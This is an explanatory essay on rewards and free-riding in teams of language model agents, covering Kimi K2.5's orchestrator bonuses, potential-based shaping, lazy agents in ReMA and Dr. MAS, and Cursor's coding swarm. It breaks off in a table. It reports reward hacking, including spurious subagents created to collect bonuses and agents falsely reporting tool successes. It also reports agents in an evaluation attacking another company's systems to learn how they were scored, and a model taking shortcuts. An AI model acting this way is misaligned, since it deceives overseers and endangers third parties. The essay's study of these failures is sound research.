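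For costs of this form, let fᵢ be the effect of effort on the joint result in situation i, and let gᵢ be its effect on the score. With the best possible weight, a module trained on the score achieves this share of the best surplus:

(Σ fᵢgᵢ)² / (Σ fᵢ² × Σ gᵢ²)

In the example, the share is 2²/(2 × 4), or one half. It is 1 only if the score is proportional to the joint result in every situation. A developer who compares a score with the joint result only on average could therefore miss a serious distortion.

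### The bonuses in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a mixture of the joint result and local bonuses. In this system a lead agent, called the orchestrator, decides whether to do a task itself or to create subagents that work on parts of it at the same time. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the orchestrator's reward as

λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final answer. The orchestrator receives r_parallel for creating subagents and r_finish based on the share of subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses.

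Moonshot added the bonus for creating subagents to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. Serial collapse is a local optimum, much like the mediocre equilibrium in Claus and Boutilier's game. An orchestrator that has not learned to divide a task well may get worse results from delegating than from working alone. Training on the final answer then discourages it from delegating, so it never learns to delegate well.

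But an orchestrator can collect the bonus by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the bonus for finished subtasks to prevent it. The following invented figures, which assume a bonus of 0.2 for creating subagents and up to 0.1 for finished subtasks, show why this may not be enough.

| What the orchestrator does | Tasks solved | Subtasks finished | Reward with bonuses | Reward without bonuses |
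|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | none assigned | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Works alone and gives subagents trivial errands | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task badly | 50% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Divides the task well | 75% | 100% | 1.05 | 0.75 |

The bonuses make dividing a task badly more rewarding than working alone, which encourages the orchestrator to practice dividing tasks. However, they reward assigning trivial subtasks even more. An orchestrator loses the bonus for finished subtasks if it assigns impossible work, but it can still earn that bonus by assigning pointless work that subagents finish easily.

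Moonshot therefore reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the final answer counted. In the example, this removes the advantage of trivial errands. But if the bonuses disappear while the orchestrator still divides tasks badly, working alone becomes the better choice again. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published the exact schedule. Zhang also found no method in the survey for deriving one from training progress.

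The other safeguard was the way Moonshot counted steps. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is

Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

where S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and S_sub,ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number that subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts.

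Suppose a task requires 60 steps of work. An orchestrator that spends one step dividing it equally among four subagents uses 1 + 15 = 16 critical steps. If one subagent gets 45 steps of work and the other three get 5 each, the count rises to 46 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the work equally but adds twenty subagents that each take one useless step, the count is still 16.

Moonshot limited the number of critical steps in training and chose tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searches across many independent sources. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes the limit as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. With a limit of 30 critical steps, for example, an orchestrator could finish the 60-step task only by dividing it. These two choices may well have done more than the bonuses to keep the orchestrator delegating at the end of training,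 because delegation now improved the final answer.

The critical-step count neither rewards nor penalizes the orchestrator for creating useless subagents, although the company still pays for their computing time. An orchestrator that learned to create useless subagents while the bonuses were high might therefore keep doing so after the bonuses were gone, unless these subagents made the final answer worse.

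Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran from saved versions of the model that stayed fixed throughout, and the orchestrator treated their answers as observations from its environment. The technical report gives two reasons for fixing the subagents, unstable training and ambiguous credit. Credit is ambiguous because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their work properly. Fixed subagents also could not learn to pursue a score of their own, and in this respect they resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's employees on a fixed wage. However, they could not learn to work better together either.

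On a broad search task, the swarm of agents had an F1 score (a combined measure of completeness and correctness) of 79.0%, against 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. These results are good evidence that the arrangement as a whole worked. They don't show how much the bonuses contributed, because the comparison is with a single agent and not with a swarm whose orchestrator was trained without bonuses. The technical report also describes spurious parallelism but doesn't give a figure for how often it happened.

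### Other ways to raise a score

Zhang lists five ways training can go wrong in teams of language model agents. One, the lazy agent, arises under a shared reward, and the other four arise from more local scores. Zhang writes that researchers have directly measured at least two of the five but does not say which, so the table gives the evidence that Zhang or Moonshot offers for each of the four.

| Failure | Reward that encourages it | Evidence | Countermeasure |
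|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents with nothing useful to do | Bonus for parallel work | Moonshot describes it, with no rate | Bonus for finished subtasks, critical steps |
| Long messages with little content | Judge's score for each message | Zhang reports observations in debates, with no rate | Reward for settling the debate |
| Unnecessary use of tools | Reward for each successful call | Zhang describes it, with no rate | Reward that depends on the final result |
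| Judge and agents drifting together | Score from a judge in the same model family | Tests for critics can reveal it, Zhang gives no rate | Training the judge against a formal proof checker |

Zhang also names the main risk for each of eight kinds of reward, though several of these risks are more expectations than findings. An agent rewarded for every step could add steps, and one rewarded for using tools could report successes that never happened. Agents with separate scoring rules for their roles could work to incompatible standards. In a reward with many terms, one large term could outweigh the others. Every method in the survey that combines several rewards uses hand-tuned weights.

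Methods with many extra rewards also tend to have smaller reported improvements over their own baselines than methods with few. Zhang suggests that agents may be exploiting the extra rewards, but treats this only as a hypothesis because the methods used different tests and baselines. Developers may also add more rewards to tasks that are harder to improve on, which would produce the same pattern.

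Agents may also study the scoring itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organization METR, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. This happened during a test, not during training on local scores, but it suggests that a developer cannot assume agents won't know how a score works.

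### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Some local rewards cause no distortion. One is the difference reward, which requires a simulator or a formula for the joint result. Another, which requires neither, gives a module credit for progress and takes the credit back if the module undoes that progress.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the theory of these rewards in 1999. The developer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives a number to every situation the module can be in. When the module moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

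F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the training method multiplies a reward for each step of delay.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) gives an invented example of the problem this solves. Robots meant to assemble furniture earn points for picking up screws, so they pick up and drop the same screw over and over. If Φ is the number of screws a robot is holding and γ is 1, the robot earns 1 point for picking up a screw and loses 1 for dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

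The same cancellation works over a whole run. For a run of three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the intermediate terms cancel. If every final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run began and not on what the module did. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

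The potential must depend on the situation alone, the extra reward must use the same discount factor as the rest of training, and the module must not keep any potential at the end. A robot that finishes while holding ten spare screws must give back the ten points it got for them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so any extra reward for moving between situations that lacks this form will change the best policy in at least one task.

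Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why these rewards can speed up learning even though they cancel. Consider a module that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action and receives the extra rewards. A second module receives no extra rewards, but begins with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). After an ordinary reward of r, the second module corrects its estimate in proportion to

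r + γ(max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

where max Q(s′, ·) is the first module's highest estimate in the new situation. Rearranged, this is r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), which is exactly the correction that the first module makes. The two modules learn in step, so the extra reward amounts to a head start in the form of a better first guess.

The equivalence also limits how much the method helps with noise. A good guess saves many trials, but a module can correct a bad one only by learning from the joint reward, which is as noisy as before.

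Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the 1999 guarantee as applying to a single agent. The cancellation also works in a team if each module has its own potential function, because each module's total still changes by an amount it can't influence. Each module therefore gains or loses as much as before by changing its policy, so the team has the same equilibria. However, the team may reach a different equilibrium because the modules begin with different guesses, so a poor choice of potentials could do lasting harm in a team with several equilibria.

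Potential-based rewards have no effect in some of the methods developers use to train language models. In GRPO, all the attempts in a group start from the same situation, so with γ = 1 the extra rewards add the same constant to each attempt's total, and subtracting the group average removes it. For these rewards to have an effect, a developer would need a method that gives credit to individual steps.

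Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents is not potential-based, because the orchestrator keeps it after the subagents have finished. The bonus therefore changed the goal while its weight was above zero. Zhang argues that an orchestrator will later exploit any bonus that gets it to create subagents early in training. This is a fair description of Moonshot's bonus, but it is too strong as a general claim, because an orchestrator can't increase its total from a potential-based bonus.

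Developers often use extra rewards that lack this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a running humanoid robot, most reports of faster learning from potential-based rewards come from small problems such as grid worlds, and most successful work in robotics has used simpler extra rewards that can change the best policy. One reason may be that useful advice is often hard to express as a value for each situation. For example, "send short messages" is advice about an agent's actions, and a developer would have to turn it into a number that rates how promising the current state of the team's work is.

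Su and colleagues propose that language models should write the rewards instead, starting from a plain-language description and revising them based on how the agents behave. They cite EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks and did better than human experts on 83% of them. This work was mostly on single agents, and Su and colleagues only propose experiments to test the idea on teams. A model that processes the record of a run might detect that the robots are dropping screws sooner than a busy engineer would. But the rewards it writes are still numerical scores, and agents can exploit them in the same ways until a person or a model detects the problem.

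## Whether modules trained together stop contributing

The four views lead to different predictions about modules that train together on one reward. If modules free-ride, each should contribute less as the team grows, and more training should not help. If they have no reason to shirk, a module should hold back only when its objective penalizes contributing. If the problem is noise, contributions should recover with enough trials. If the problem is local scores, modules without them should be unaffected. Most of the relevant experiments used only two or three modules, so they provide little evidence about team size. But several modules in these experiments stopped contributing during training, and the details help to identify the causes.

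### The lazy agents of 2017

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) popularized the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent could see only a few squares around it. In the game of Fetch, an agent earned the team 3 points for picking up an object on the far side of the maze and 5 more for bringing it back. Both agents received the team's points, and neither lost points for moving.

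In some runs, one agent learned to do the task while the other did almost nothing. Sunehag and colleagues explain that once one agent has learned something useful, the other agent's exploration gets in its way. Suppose the first agent can earn 800 points by making 100 trips through a corridor in one game. If the second agent wanders into the corridor and delays it, the first agent may make only 80 trips and earn 640. The second agent has not yet learned to fetch anything, so every attempt to explore seems to lower the team's score by 160 points. It learns to stay out of the way, even if two skilled agents would earn more than one.

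Laziness also appeared when a single learning program controlled both agents. The program received the whole reward and chose both agents' actions, so it had no other decision maker to free-ride on. It had found a mediocre solution, much like the poor equilibrium in Claus and Boutilier's game.

Value decomposition generally improved results, but the laziness persisted in the one-corridor version of Fetch when the two agents had separate networks. It disappeared when they shared weights and each received a label for its role. Sharing weights helps here because the agents need the same skill. Whatever one learns about fetching, the other learns too, so neither can fall far behind.

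### A reasoning agent that writes blanks

A later case shows that agents can stop contributing even when they share weights. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two language model agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent carries out the calculations. In the version with several rounds of conversation, both agents use the same weights and differ only in their instructions. The team receives one reward at the end, and the training method, a form of GRPO, applies it to every turn.

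Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that the reasoning agent in this system often came to write blanks or merely summarize what the planning agent had written. (Zhiwei Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who wrote the surveys cited earlier.) In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planning agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank. The planning agent then ended the discussion, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which the reasoning agent could have found by counting the letters itself.

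Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by masking one message at a time, so that the model could not attend to it while producing the next message. They compared the model's predicted probabilities with and without the mask using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, suppose the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it can read a message, and 0.5 each when it can't. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

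This is a reasonable test for blanks, but it measures influence rather than usefulness. A confident mistake that misleads the other agent would score highly, while a correct check that only confirms the plan might score close to zero despite being useful to the team.

Zhang and colleagues report that both agents had substantial influence before training. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero as the planning agent came to dominate. They also report scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

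| Team | MATH500 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | 375 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | 372 |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 | 378 |
| Fourth configuration | 78.4 | 392 |

The fourth configuration is almost certainly the paper's own method, Dr. MAMR. The text describes only the first three, but the main results give Dr. MAMR a score of 78.6, which is one problem more.

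The first three scores are too close to conclude much from. With 500 problems, a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a difference of three or six problems (0.6 or 1.2 points) could easily be chance.

It is also unclear which systems produced the first two scores. Wan and colleagues had already published 75.00 and 74.40 on MATH500 for the same base model, but for different arrangements. The 75.00 came from one model reasoning step by step, and the 74.40 from a single exchange between two agents with separate weights. The two papers' scores for step-by-step prompting match on all seven tests, and their ReMA scores match on four, so Zhang and colleagues may have carried some figures over from the earlier work. If so, the fall from 75.0 to 74.4 does not measure what happened to the team whose reasoning agent stopped contributing. In Wan and colleagues' experiments with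 shared weights and several rounds, training raised average accuracy across seven tests by about 5% in the best configuration.

The measurements of influence are better evidence of laziness than these scores, because they track the agents during training. But the ReMA team was also becoming unstable, and its reward fell to zero after 150 training steps. Wan and colleagues noticed that some limits on message length and the number of rounds led to endless repetition or empty replies. Some of the blanks could therefore be an early symptom of the whole model failing in training.

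Shared weights did not prevent laziness here because the agents had different instructions. One network can learn to write a full solution when instructed to plan and to leave its output blank when instructed to reason. In Fetch, by contrast, both agents had the same job.

### Whether dividing by the number of turns rewards silence

Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula. ReMA divides each run's contribution to the update by T, its number of turns, so that long conversations do not dominate training. If Z is the update that a turn would otherwise contribute, the actual contribution is

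g = Z/T

A turn in a short run carries more weight than a turn in a long one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this weighting trains the model to favor short runs, and that a reasoning agent can shorten a run by contributing nothing.

The argument works for successful runs. Suppose that at one point in a conversation, the reasoning agent either writes a blank, which leads to a run of 2 turns, or does real work, which leads to a run of 6. If half of all attempts at the problem succeed, GRPO gives each success an adjusted reward of +1 and each failure −1. Dividing by the number of turns gives the reasoning agent's choice the following weight.

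| Result | Blank, 2 turns | Real work, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.17 |

A blank gets three times as much encouragement as work does after a success, and three times as much discouragement after a failure. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter of two failed runs "is penalized less," but their formula implies the opposite. Their theorem concerns only the size of the update, and a larger update after a failure is a larger penalty. They also mention earlier work that found that dividing by the number of words favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Dividing by the number of turns should have the same two effects.

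If blanks and real work each succeed half the time, encouragement and discouragement cancel, and both have an average weight of zero. If blanks succeed 40% of the time and real work 60%, the average weight is −0.10 for blanks and +0.03 for real work, so training moves the agent toward real work.

This holds for other numbers too. Let the agent write a blank with probability π, and let p_B and p_W be the success rates after a blank and after real work. When all the attempts share the same opening, the average push toward blanks is proportional to

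(p_B − p_W) × [(1 − π)/T_B + π/T_W]

where T_B and T_W are the numbers of turns. The part in square brackets is always positive, so the division changes how fast the agent learns but not which choice it learns to prefer.

A bias can appear when attempts at the same problem begin differently. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but 80% succeed after a good opening plan, whatever the reasoning agent does. The adjusted reward after a good plan then averages (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Dividing by the number of turns gives +0.3 for a blank (two turns) and +0.1 for work (six turns), which favors blanks. After a bad plan with a 20% success rate, the weights are −0.3 and −0.1, which favor work. The agent might therefore learn to produce blanks when the plan looks good and to work when it looks bad. This could explain some of the blanks, but not a general shift toward them.

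The experiments give some evidence that the division does harm. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into their method, accuracy fell on all four tests they report, including from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench. However, removing the division also makes the updates from long runs larger, much as a higher learning rate would, and they compared accuracy rather than the reasoning agent's influence. They also found that runs with blanks or copied replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, but this would be true whatever caused the blanks, because a blank leaves less to discuss.

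Wan and colleagues' set-up suggests two other explanations. One is that working through a calculation was risky for the reasoning agent, because they ended a run and set its reward to zero if an agent's reply was too long. Writing a blank avoided that risk. The other is that the planning agent may solve the problem first. Once it has written a full solution, as in the ELLIPSE example, the reasoning agent can add only a check. Wan and colleagues took away a point if the planning agent wrote a final answer in the single-exchange version, but they describe no such penalty for the longer conversations. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to discourage trivial replies also addressed this possibility, because they told the planning agent to leave the final calculation to its partner.

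### Rewarding influence

Dr. MAMR removes the division by turns and adds a small reward for messages that influence the next message. An estimate of influence from a single message may depend too much on its exact wording, so the method averages over messages with nearly the same meaning in different runs. The reasoning agent can also discard its earlier replies and start again. It earns a reward if discarding them makes a correct final answer more likely, or an incorrect one less likely.

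With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. Both agents' influence also rose during training, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork, because the method rewards influence directly and an agent could raise its influence by being distracting. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence, although Dr. MAMR also began with extra training on examples of restarting that GPT-4o helped to write.

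Two of the published formulas need correction or explanation. The formula for influence takes the log probability of the next message with the earlier message masked, then subtracts its log probability with the earlier message visible. The result is normally negative when the earlier message helps to produce the next one, so adding it to the reward would favor messages with no influence. Since influence rose, the error is probably in the paper and not in the code.

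The other formula is for an experiment in which a separate model scored each turn. It adds the score to the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, instead of adding it to the reward. GRPO uses this ratio to limit the size of updates. Once the ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, a success has no further effect on the policy but a failure still does. Adding a score of 0.5 to a ratio near 1 would therefore stop the model learning from its successes but not from its failures. Training collapsed within 30 steps, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to exploit the scores. If the code followed the formula, adding the score to the ratio could have caused the collapse without any exploitation.

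### A search agent that nobody called

In another team, one agent stopped contributing because another stopped giving it work. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained three agents to answer factual questions. A verifier called a search agent if the team needed more information and an answer agent if it had enough. When the agents were three separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, training them with ordinary GRPO led the team to stop searching altogether. Its accuracy averaged 28.0% on seven tests, compared with 42.1% for a single trained agent.

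The search agent was idle because its training had broken down, not because it was shirking. Its updates had grown so large that the measured size of its gradient passed 80, then stopped being a valid number. It makes sense for a verifier to stop calling a search agent that no longer works.

Feng and colleagues trace the large updates to GRPO's use of one average and one standard deviation for all attempts at a question, even though some agents take part in only some of those attempts. Suppose four attempts succeed without a search, and a fifth makes three searches and fails. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each of the three searches gets an adjusted reward of (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. The search agent therefore receives only strong penalties, even though its searches may have been good.

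For agent k, this multiplies the average squared size of the update by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over the agent's own messages. In the example, σₖ is 0 and μₖ is 0, so the factor is 0.64/0.16 = 4.

The remedy is to adjust each agent's rewards with its own average and standard deviation, which makes the factor 1. In the example, the search agent would receive no update because all its rewards are the same. Using both the agent's own average and its own standard deviation raised the team's accuracy from 28.0% to 43.8%. Using only the average gave 39.1%, and using only the standard deviation gave 42.9%.

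These comparisons are strong evidence that the adjustment of rewards caused the failure, because Feng and colleagues changed nothing else. Their explanation of the size of the updates is less complete. They write that the factor can grow without limit, but it can't exceed 4 in the groups of five attempts they used for this task, because no value among five can be more than two standard deviations from the average. The factor can at most double the typical size of an update. The gradient rose above 80, so the early distortions must have pushed the agent into a state where its updates grew for other reasons.

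The failure was also unusual. The new adjustment raised accuracy by only 1 to 2.4 points in the other three search teams, which used smaller models or shared weights. This suggests that the adjustment is mainly useful for preventing an occasional severe failure.

### Modules inside one network

Backpropagation avoids the noise that other modules add to a shared reward, but a module trained this way can still contribute very little.

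Suppose two modules each have one adjustable weight, w₁ and w₂, and their outputs add up to a prediction that should equal 1. Training reduces the squared error (1 − w₁ − w₂)²/2. At each step, each weight changes by the remaining error, 1 − w₁ − w₂, times its module's learning rate. Both weights start at zero. The learning rate is 0.09 for the first module and 0.01 for the second, so the first learns nine times as fast.

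| Training steps | First module | Second module | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.895 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| End of training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first module always moves nine times as far as the second, so it ends up supplying 90% of the prediction. The second stops improving because no error remains for it to correct. This example has no noise, no penalty for effort and no conflict of interest, and either module could have made the whole prediction alone.

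The unequal split does no harm while both modules keep working. But if the first module's input later goes missing, the prediction falls to 0.1. It would have fallen only to 0.5 if the modules had learned at the same speed.

Penalizing effort would make this pair more equal. If training also penalizes each weight by λw²/2, the best solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ), or about 0.498 each when λ is 0.01. Because this penalty grows with the square of the weight, splitting a job between two modules incurs a smaller total penalty than giving it all to one. A fixed penalty for every message would instead concentrate the work in one module, because the total penalty would be lowest if the other sent no messages.

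The two-weight example is a simplified version of what researchers call modality competition, which can occur in networks that combine different types of input, such as video and sound. If the sound is easier to learn from, the network may predict the training examples accurately before it has learned much from the video. The remaining error is then small, so the part of the network that processes video receives only a small gradient. Yu Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 that joint training can leave a simplified network relying on only some of its input types, and that the random starting weights help to determine which ones. The network then makes worse predictions on new examples if the neglected input would have helped with them.

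Mixture-of-experts models can have a more extreme version of the problem. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert that the router doesn't choose has no effect on the output, so it gets no gradient from the final score. Suppose two experts start with an error of 1, and the router sends every token to whichever has the lower error so far. If the router happens to start with the first expert and that expert's error falls to 0.9, the second will never receive a token, even if it could eventually have reached a lower error.

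Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described this cycle in 2017. The router chose a few experts more often, so those experts learned faster and were then chosen even more. The team added a penalty for uneven use of the experts. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, mainly relies instead on raising the routing score of experts that have received too few tokens and lowering it for those that have received too many. Both methods spread the work across the experts, but neither measures whether the work is useful. An even workload is another local score, and an expert can process its full share of tokens while adding little to the result.

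### Sorting the cases by cause

In one experiment, Wan and colleagues let the planning agent choose whether to break a problem into parts, rewrite it or do nothing. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to choose according to the problem's difficulty, while one with 1 billion soon did nothing every time. Wan and colleagues attribute this to penalties for badly formatted output, which the small model could avoid by writing as little as possible. For instance, if rewriting a problem raised the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points but led to a one-point penalty 5% of the time, the agent would do better to leave the problem alone. Another possible explanation is that the small model's rewrites did not help.

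| Module that stopped contributing | Most likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent in Fetch | Another module learned first | Its exploration obstructs an agent that already earns points |
| Reasoning agent in ReMA | Unsettled | A length limit, an early lead for the planning agent and unstable training could each produce blanks |
| Small planning agent in ReMA | Effort cost | Doing nothing avoids formatting penalties |
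| Search agent in Dr. MAS | Distorted signal | Changing the adjustment of rewards repaired the team |
| Slow part of a network with several inputs | Another module learned first | The gradient shrinks as the faster part removes the error |
| Unused expert | Another module learned first, which left this one with no signal | The router sends it no tokens |

In the most common pattern among these cases, one module improves early and removes the others' opportunity or reason to learn. Free riding in the economists' sense isn't needed to explain any of the cases, because no module received only a share of the joint reward. None is a clear example of ordinary noise either, since noise would make modules too active as often as too inactive. The search agent comes closest, but its signal was also badly scaled.

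An experiment on ReMA could separate the possible causes by changing three things independently. Developers could make 128 attempts at each problem instead of the 16 that Wan and colleagues used, which would reduce the noise. They could remove the rule that gives overlong replies a reward of zero, which would reduce the penalty for contributing. They could also give the agents separate weights and train the reasoning agent first, with the planning agent frozen, then compare this with training in the opposite order.

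If noise is the cause, the reasoning agent should contribute more when it has more attempts to learn from. If the cause is that contributing lowers the reward, or that the planning agent has an early lead, extra attempts should not help. They may even make the reasoning agent stop contributing sooner, because it will learn more reliably that blank outputs earn more reward. If the length limit is the cause, removing it should help whichever agent trains first. If an early lead is the cause, the agent that trains second should be the one that stops contributing.

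A further comparison could test Zhang and colleagues' explanation directly by dividing by the number of turns only in failed runs. This should make the team's conversations shorter according to their text, but longer according to their formula.

Testing every combination of the three changes, with three repeats of each, would take 24 training runs. Wan and colleagues' smaller experiments used eight graphics processors for about 30 hours, so 24 runs of that size would need roughly 5,800 processor-hours, and the runs with 128 attempts would add considerably to this. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but the smaller experiments used only 133 problems, and the two agents might learn to solve them all before either became lazy.

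## Whether teams of language model agents free-ride in use

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has run hundreds of coding agents at once on a single project. At first, it gave the agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file, where each agent could see what the others were doing and claim a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Cursor published in January 2026, that these agents became risk-averse, making small, safe changes and avoiding difficult tasks. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

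This looks like the laziness that training produced in some modules, but Lin mentions no training on the project's result. Many other agent teams probably lack such training too. Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), observed that many multi-agent systems were based on elaborate prompts, though it did not expect this to last. Kimi K2.5 is an exception, since its orchestrator learned from the team's result. Where there is no team reward, low effort must come from the models' habits or from how the work is organized.

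An agent in a team of language model agents might contribute little because it has something to gain by holding back, because responsibility for a problem is unclear, or because it is imitating how people behave in groups, which it learned from human writing. It might also be trying to help but failing because the agents get in one another's way.

Cursor's agents interfered with one another's work. At first an agent had to lock the shared file before changing it, and agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and made an agent's update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided hard tasks.

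Avoiding large tasks can be sensible when other agents are editing the same code. Suppose other agents change the files a task depends on at random times, once an hour on average. A change that takes ten minutes has an 85% chance of finishing before those files change, while one that takes three hours has a 5% chance. An agent that chose small changes for this reason would not be shirking. Lin doesn't say whether such conflicts explain the behavior.

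Cursor solved most of the trouble by separating roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks. Workers each finished one task without coordinating with other workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The workers pushed their changes to the same branch with few conflicts.

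The workers' persistence is some evidence against a general tendency to avoid hard tasks, since agents with that tendency would presumably also avoid hard tasks that a planner gave them. But besides making somebody responsible for each task, the new arrangement gave the agents fresh starts and probably reduced collisions. Lin reports neither a controlled comparison to separate these effects nor a count of the hard tasks that agents attempted under each arrangement. Lin also found that one model, Opus 4.5, tended to stop early and take shortcuts, which it may also do when working alone.

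### Games in which holding back pays

A more direct way to look for a motive is to have language models play a game in which each player gains by free riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game much like the one Grosse and colleagues ran with students. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. It also received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. If all seven agents joined the same group, each got back only 0.23 of a token for every token it contributed.

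The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. In the table, a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer counts as free riding.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
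| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed 9.5 tokens on average, compared with 15.4 for the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may make models less cooperative, but in their results o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. The two groups of models also differed in many other ways, and all of them are now old.

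The game shows that some models free-ride when the rules reward it, even if nobody tells them to maximize their tokens. It is harder to say whether they free-ride in order to gain tokens. Many economics textbooks describe public goods games and conclude that a selfish player contributes nothing, and a model could reproduce that conclusion without having any stake in the outcome. In either case, the game supplies a private payoff, which a coding agent on a company's project usually doesn't have.

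Users can give agents a private motive, however. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for such games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. Simulated users then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In larger groups, this led to mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs.

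In the simulated public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 token gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Free riding spread because users copied it from one another, while the models followed the instructions they were given. This could happen among assistants that serve different people, but is less of a concern when one company writes the instructions for the whole team.

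### Whether games predict teamwork

Games would still be useful if they showed which models make good teammates. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested this with 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). The models played six games. Copies of each model then formed four small teams that worked in sequence to analyze a dataset and write a scientific report, sharing one computing budget. A separate language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

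The detailed results are much more mixed than Kumar and colleagues' claim that cooperative behavior in the games robustly predicts success in the scientific work. The table shows the average change in scores associated with an increase of one standard deviation in a game measure, after adjusting for the models' size, general ability and behavior in the other games.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
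|---|---|---|---|
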